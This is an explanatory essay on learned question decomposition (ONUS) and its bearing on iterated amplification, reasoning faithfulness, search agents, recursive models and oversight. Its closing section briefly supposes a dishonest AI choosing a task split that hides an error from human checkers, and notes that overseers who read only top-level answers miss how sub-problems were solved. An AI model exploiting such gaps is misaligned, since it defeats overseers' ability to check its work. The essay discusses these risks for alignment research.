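1. ONUS asked "Who is Annie Morton?" The ensemble returned a sentence describing her as an American model, born on October 8, 1970.
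2. ONUS asked "When was Terry Richardson born?" The ensemble returned a sentence about Kenton Terry Richardson, an English footballer who played for Hartlepool United, born on July 26, 1999.
3. The recomposition model answered "Annie Morton".

The question almost certainly means the fashion photographer Terry Richardson, who has photographed Morton. He was born on August 14, 1965, five years before Morton, so the correct answer is Terry Richardson. The footballer's paragraph was presumably one of the distractors, picked because it contains the right name.

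The example partly supports the claim about interpretability. A bare answer of "Annie Morton" would give a user no reason for suspicion, but the sentence about a footballer born in 1999 makes the mistake easy to spot for a user who knows which Richardson the question means. A user who doesn't know would see two dates of birth and a conclusion that follows from them, which might make the wrong answer more convincing.

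It is less certain that the footballer's date of birth caused the answer. Perez and colleagues observe that the final answers in their examples are consistent with the sub-answers, as this one is. But the recomposition model also reads the original question and all ten paragraphs, and it can answer many questions without sub-answers, as the baseline does. With only two people to choose from, a random guess would also agree with the retrieved dates half the time. A direct test would keep the trained model fixed, replace the footballer's sentence with one giving the photographer's date of birth, and see whether the answer changed. The experiment with random names doesn't test this, because the recomposition model in that experiment trained on random names and could have learned to ignore them.

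## What alignment researchers took from the result, and how later work bears on it

Perez and colleagues posted their preprint in February 2020. In April, the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest edited by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, covered it in issue 95 under the heading "Iterated Amplification". A contributor who signs as Zach summarized the paper and gave an opinion, and Shah then added his own.

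Zach thought ONUS performed about as well as systems with human-made decompositions partly because its unsupervised approach can draw on huge numbers of questions from the web. This is plausible for the simple questions, but the additional hard questions did not improve the answers. Zach also noticed that the pairing formula makes decompositions into more than two parts unlikely, and wondered whether the procedure would still be useful if it ran on its own output to create sub-sub-questions.

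Shah's opinion links the result to amplification, which can only be as capable as its method of splitting hard questions and combining the answers. In Shah's view, the paper showed that "even a very basic unsupervised approach" to splitting can work quite well, "at least for current AI systems". Shah describes this approach as picking the most similar simpler questions, which is only the retrieval step that comes before ONUS training. But retrieval alone produced between half and two thirds of the gain, depending on the version of the test, so Shah's conclusion holds even for that step alone. Shah also reports a private comment from Perez, who expected the best long-term approach to be semi-supervised, combining a few labelled examples with a lot of unlabelled data.

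The paper is also one of four references in Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a chapter of a 2022 programming primer. Another is the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The chapter presents a short program that gets sub-questions from a language model, has the model answer them, and puts the answers before the original question as background. A depth setting controls the number of layers of sub-questions. At depth 0 the model answers directly, and at depth 2 the sub-questions have sub-questions of their own. This is the recursion Zach asked about, although the chapter does not measure whether it improves the answers. Two of the exercises are to fix weaknesses that ONUS shares. The model answers each sub-question without being told what it is for, and it answers them all at once, so an early answer cannot influence a later question.

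### From ONUS to amplification

Neither Shah nor Ought presents ONUS as a test of amplification as a whole, and it would be a poor one:

| What amplification needs | In the ONUS experiments |
|---|---|
| A model that can learn to split questions without a large supply of example splits | Shown, for splits into two |
| Splitting that works over several layers | Not tested |
| Steps that each require only a small part of the problem, including the combining step | Not met |
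| No need for known answers to the hard questions | Not met |
| Repeated training on the amplified answers | Absent |

The first row matters because paying human overseers to write the splits is expensive. A model that needs few examples from them would make the scheme much cheaper.

Depth matters because mistakes add up. Suppose 90% of splits are usable and one bad split ruins the final answer. A tree with three layers of two-way splits has seven splits, and all seven are usable about 48% of the time. With five layers there are 31 splits, and all of them are usable about 4% of the time. A real system might recover from some bad splits, but HotpotQA can't show how many, since most of its questions need only two steps.

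The third condition fails because the recomposition model is given the whole problem and can often solve it without the sub-answers. In factored cognition, the worker who combines the sub-answers has too little time or information to solve the whole problem, so bad sub-answers lead to a bad result.

The fourth failure matters most for alignment because amplification is meant for questions like which of two transit systems to choose, where there are no correct answers to train a recomposition model on. The fifth condition depends on a loop that ONUS doesn't have. Perez and colleagues trained each model in the pipeline once and never trained the single-hop ensemble on the answers it helped produce.

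A fair reply is that researchers can test a component before they build the whole system. These two experiments tested different components. Christiano and colleagues had tested the training loop with question decompositions from a hand-written program, and Perez and colleagues tested learned decompositions within an ordinary supervised system.

The ONUS system could tolerate poor decompositions. Its recomposition model could answer from the paragraphs when a sub-answer was useless, and even random sub-questions raised its score. Amplification has no such fallback on a problem that nobody can solve directly. ONUS therefore shows that a model can learn to produce helpful decompositions, but not that they are good enough to rely on.

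### Do sub-answers make a task easier to learn?

The following year, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, measured the value of sub-answers in a different way. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Both start with identical untrained models. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, sending that answer costs −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. After each answer, both train their models on everything sent so far, so later answers become cheaper. The total cost is

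L = Σ −log₂ pₙ(yₙ | xₙ)

where xₙ is the nth question, yₙ its answer, and pₙ the model trained on the earlier ones. (In practice they retrained only after large blocks of answers, to save computation.) If L falls when both sides also have the sub-answers, the sub-answers are useful. The total reflects how fast a model learns, whereas an ordinary test score shows only how good it is at the end.

They first checked the method on questions about pictures, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres, where knowing the two counts obviously helps, and it gave the expected result. They then applied it to HotpotQA, marking up to two paragraphs as sub-answers. They used Longformer, which can read all ten paragraphs together, unlike the 2020 baseline.

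Every source of sub-answers shortened the message. For a model without any previous language training, the order from least to most helpful was:

1. retrieved pseudo-decompositions
2. ordinary sequence-to-sequence training
3. ONUS
4. a small model trained on splits that GPT-3 had written after seeing a few examples
5. the two relevant paragraphs themselves

The fourth method is close to what Perez had predicted to Shah, and it had overtaken ONUS within a year.

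The benefit was smaller for a Longformer that had already been trained on general text, and it grew as that model got better at the task, then shrank again. Perez, Kiela and Cho suggest that a model needs some understanding of the task before sub-answers are useful, but can eventually learn the same skills from the data. This is mildly encouraging for amplification, which is meant for tasks where correct answers are scarce. However, the comparison did not include random sub-questions or a search with the original question. The best possible sub-answers in this test also only pointed to the right two paragraphs, so the test again measured the value of finding evidence.

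### Splitting for the sake of honest reasoning

By 2023 language models could split questions after seeing a few examples in a prompt. They could also reason step by step without splitting them, a method called chain of thought, which made splitting less necessary for accuracy. But the written reasoning was not always faithful, meaning it did not always reflect how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, including Perez, 2023) tested whether splitting questions would make the reasoning more faithful.

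"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" used a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, including yes/no questions from HotpotQA. In *factored decomposition*, the model lists sub-questions, answers each in a separate context without seeing the original question, and updates the list using those answers. It repeats this until it has enough information, then chooses a final answer with the original question and the sub-answers in view. An intermediate method, chain-of-thought decomposition, also uses sub-questions but keeps everything in one context.

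In one test of faithfulness, researchers inserted a mistake into one step of the model's reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

| | Examples only, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four datasets | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
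| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Final answer changed after an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition was about four points less accurate than chain of thought, but its answers depended much more on the written steps and much less on the user's suggestion. Separate contexts seem to matter, since the single-context version was the most easily swayed by the suggestion. For example, a sub-question about when a band formed does not include the user's opinion, so the opinion cannot distort the answer.

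The inserted-mistake test is close to the experiment that was missing for the two Terry Richardsons. With factored decomposition, the final answer stayed the same about two thirds of the time despite the mistake. Some of those mistakes may have been in steps that didn't matter, while others may have been in steps that mattered but may not have affected the model's answer. In a further test, where the correct option in every example was "A", the methods hardly differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found an old problem, in which the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and repeated it.

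These results come from one model, now several generations old, but they changed the case for splitting questions. In 2020 the appeal of splitting was that it improved answers. Here it gave worse answers than the main alternative but made the reasoning more trustworthy.

### Can people split hard problems?

HotpotQA suits decomposition unusually well. In 2022, alignment researchers debated the objection that most hard problems do not, as anyone who has worked at a company should know. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but together they will often produce a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law, because so much is lost when they explain things to each other.

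Ought had run an experiment that seems to support this. People took turns working on programming puzzles, with a few minutes each and a shared document for notes. According to one participant, people spent most of their time catching up on the notes and often repeated earlier work. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle alone.

The objection is consistent with some problems splitting well, as production lines show. But a plan to align AI through factored cognition needs nearly every part of the work to split well, and it could fail if one important part doesn't.

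The best reply is that copies of an AI model differ from employees in important ways. A company has to teach an elaborate procedure for dividing work to each employee, whereas a developer can train one model to follow it and then run as many copies as necessary. The relay players had no such procedure. Copies of a model may also share a goal more fully than the members of an organization do. Sceptics accepted the point about procedures, but thought that any plan relying on it should include an early test of it. ONUS hardly bears on the dispute, because its questions were designed to be easy to split.

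*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) settles a narrower question by proving that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. If each call to a model has a working space of size S, recursive calls can solve any problem that takes up to exp(O(S)) steps, a number that grows exponentially with S. A model that keeps everything in one context would need a context of that length. The theorem does not show that a model can find these decompositions, and the pieces may be tiny calculation steps that mean nothing to a human overseer.

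### Models that write their own sub-questions

ONUS's training did not reward sub-questions for being useful, but newer systems learn from that signal. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads three passages from Wikipedia, reasons, and then either searches again or answers. It is shown no examples of good queries and gets a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

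The version with 7 billion parameters answered 43.3% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Plain retrieval, which looks up passages for the original question and then answers, managed 29.9%. On the chained questions of MuSiQue, which were not part of the training, the scores were 19.6% and 5.8%. Because the model reads one result before writing the next query, it can handle chains that ONUS, with its two simultaneous sub-questions, could not. The comparison has a flaw, though: the plain-retrieval model had no training on HotpotQA, so part of the gain may come from training in general. A model that Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning without search scored only 24.2%, which suggests that training alone is not enough. (These scores count exact matches and involve searching all of Wikipedia, so they are not comparable with the F1 scores for ONUS.)

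Zach's question about sub-sub-questions now has a partial answer as well. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model and let the model write programs that cut it up and call further models on the pieces. Those models can do the same, down to a fixed depth. One test has 20 questions that each require comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. The F1 scores were:

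| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Programs, but no calls to other models | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| One layer of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two layers | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three layers | 76.0 | 21.1 |

For GPT-5, each extra layer helped, although more than half of the total gain came from being able to write programs at all. For Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, layers beyond the first did not help, and on a test of understanding computer code its score fell from 66.0 without calls to 44.0 with three layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent programming mistakes, which spread through the calls. This accumulation of errors, which a two-step benchmark could not reveal, suggests that the useful depth depends on how reliable the model is at each step.

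Choosing how to split a problem also remained difficult. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with recursive calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also included hints about how to divide the work. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32.0%.

### Capability and oversight

Both systems support decomposition as a capability, since models that issue their own sub-queries solve problems they otherwise could not. They provide much less evidence about oversight. Ought distinguishes between process-based systems, in which people supervise steps they can understand, and outcome-based systems, in which training rewards only the final result. Search-R1 is outcome-based. It writes its queries in readable English, but its training needs known answers, as the ONUS recomposition model's did, and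 the reward does not depend on whether a person could follow the search. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could catch errors by reading the sub-calls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a sub-problem gets its own context and only the answer returns to the level above. This saves space, but an overseer who reads only the top level would not see how the sub-problems were solved.

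Alignment researchers still propose splitting tasks for oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks whose results are hard to judge, and suggests that people check easier sub-tasks and use those judgments to assess the main one. It lists iterated amplification among the ways to do this. However, a dishonest system could choose the split itself and hide an error where nobody would find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this with a debate between two AI systems, designed so that an honest debater can win without working through the whole tree of sub-problems. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the AI can answer every sub-problem in the tree correctly and the argument does not depend too precisely on the probabilities assigned to the answers.
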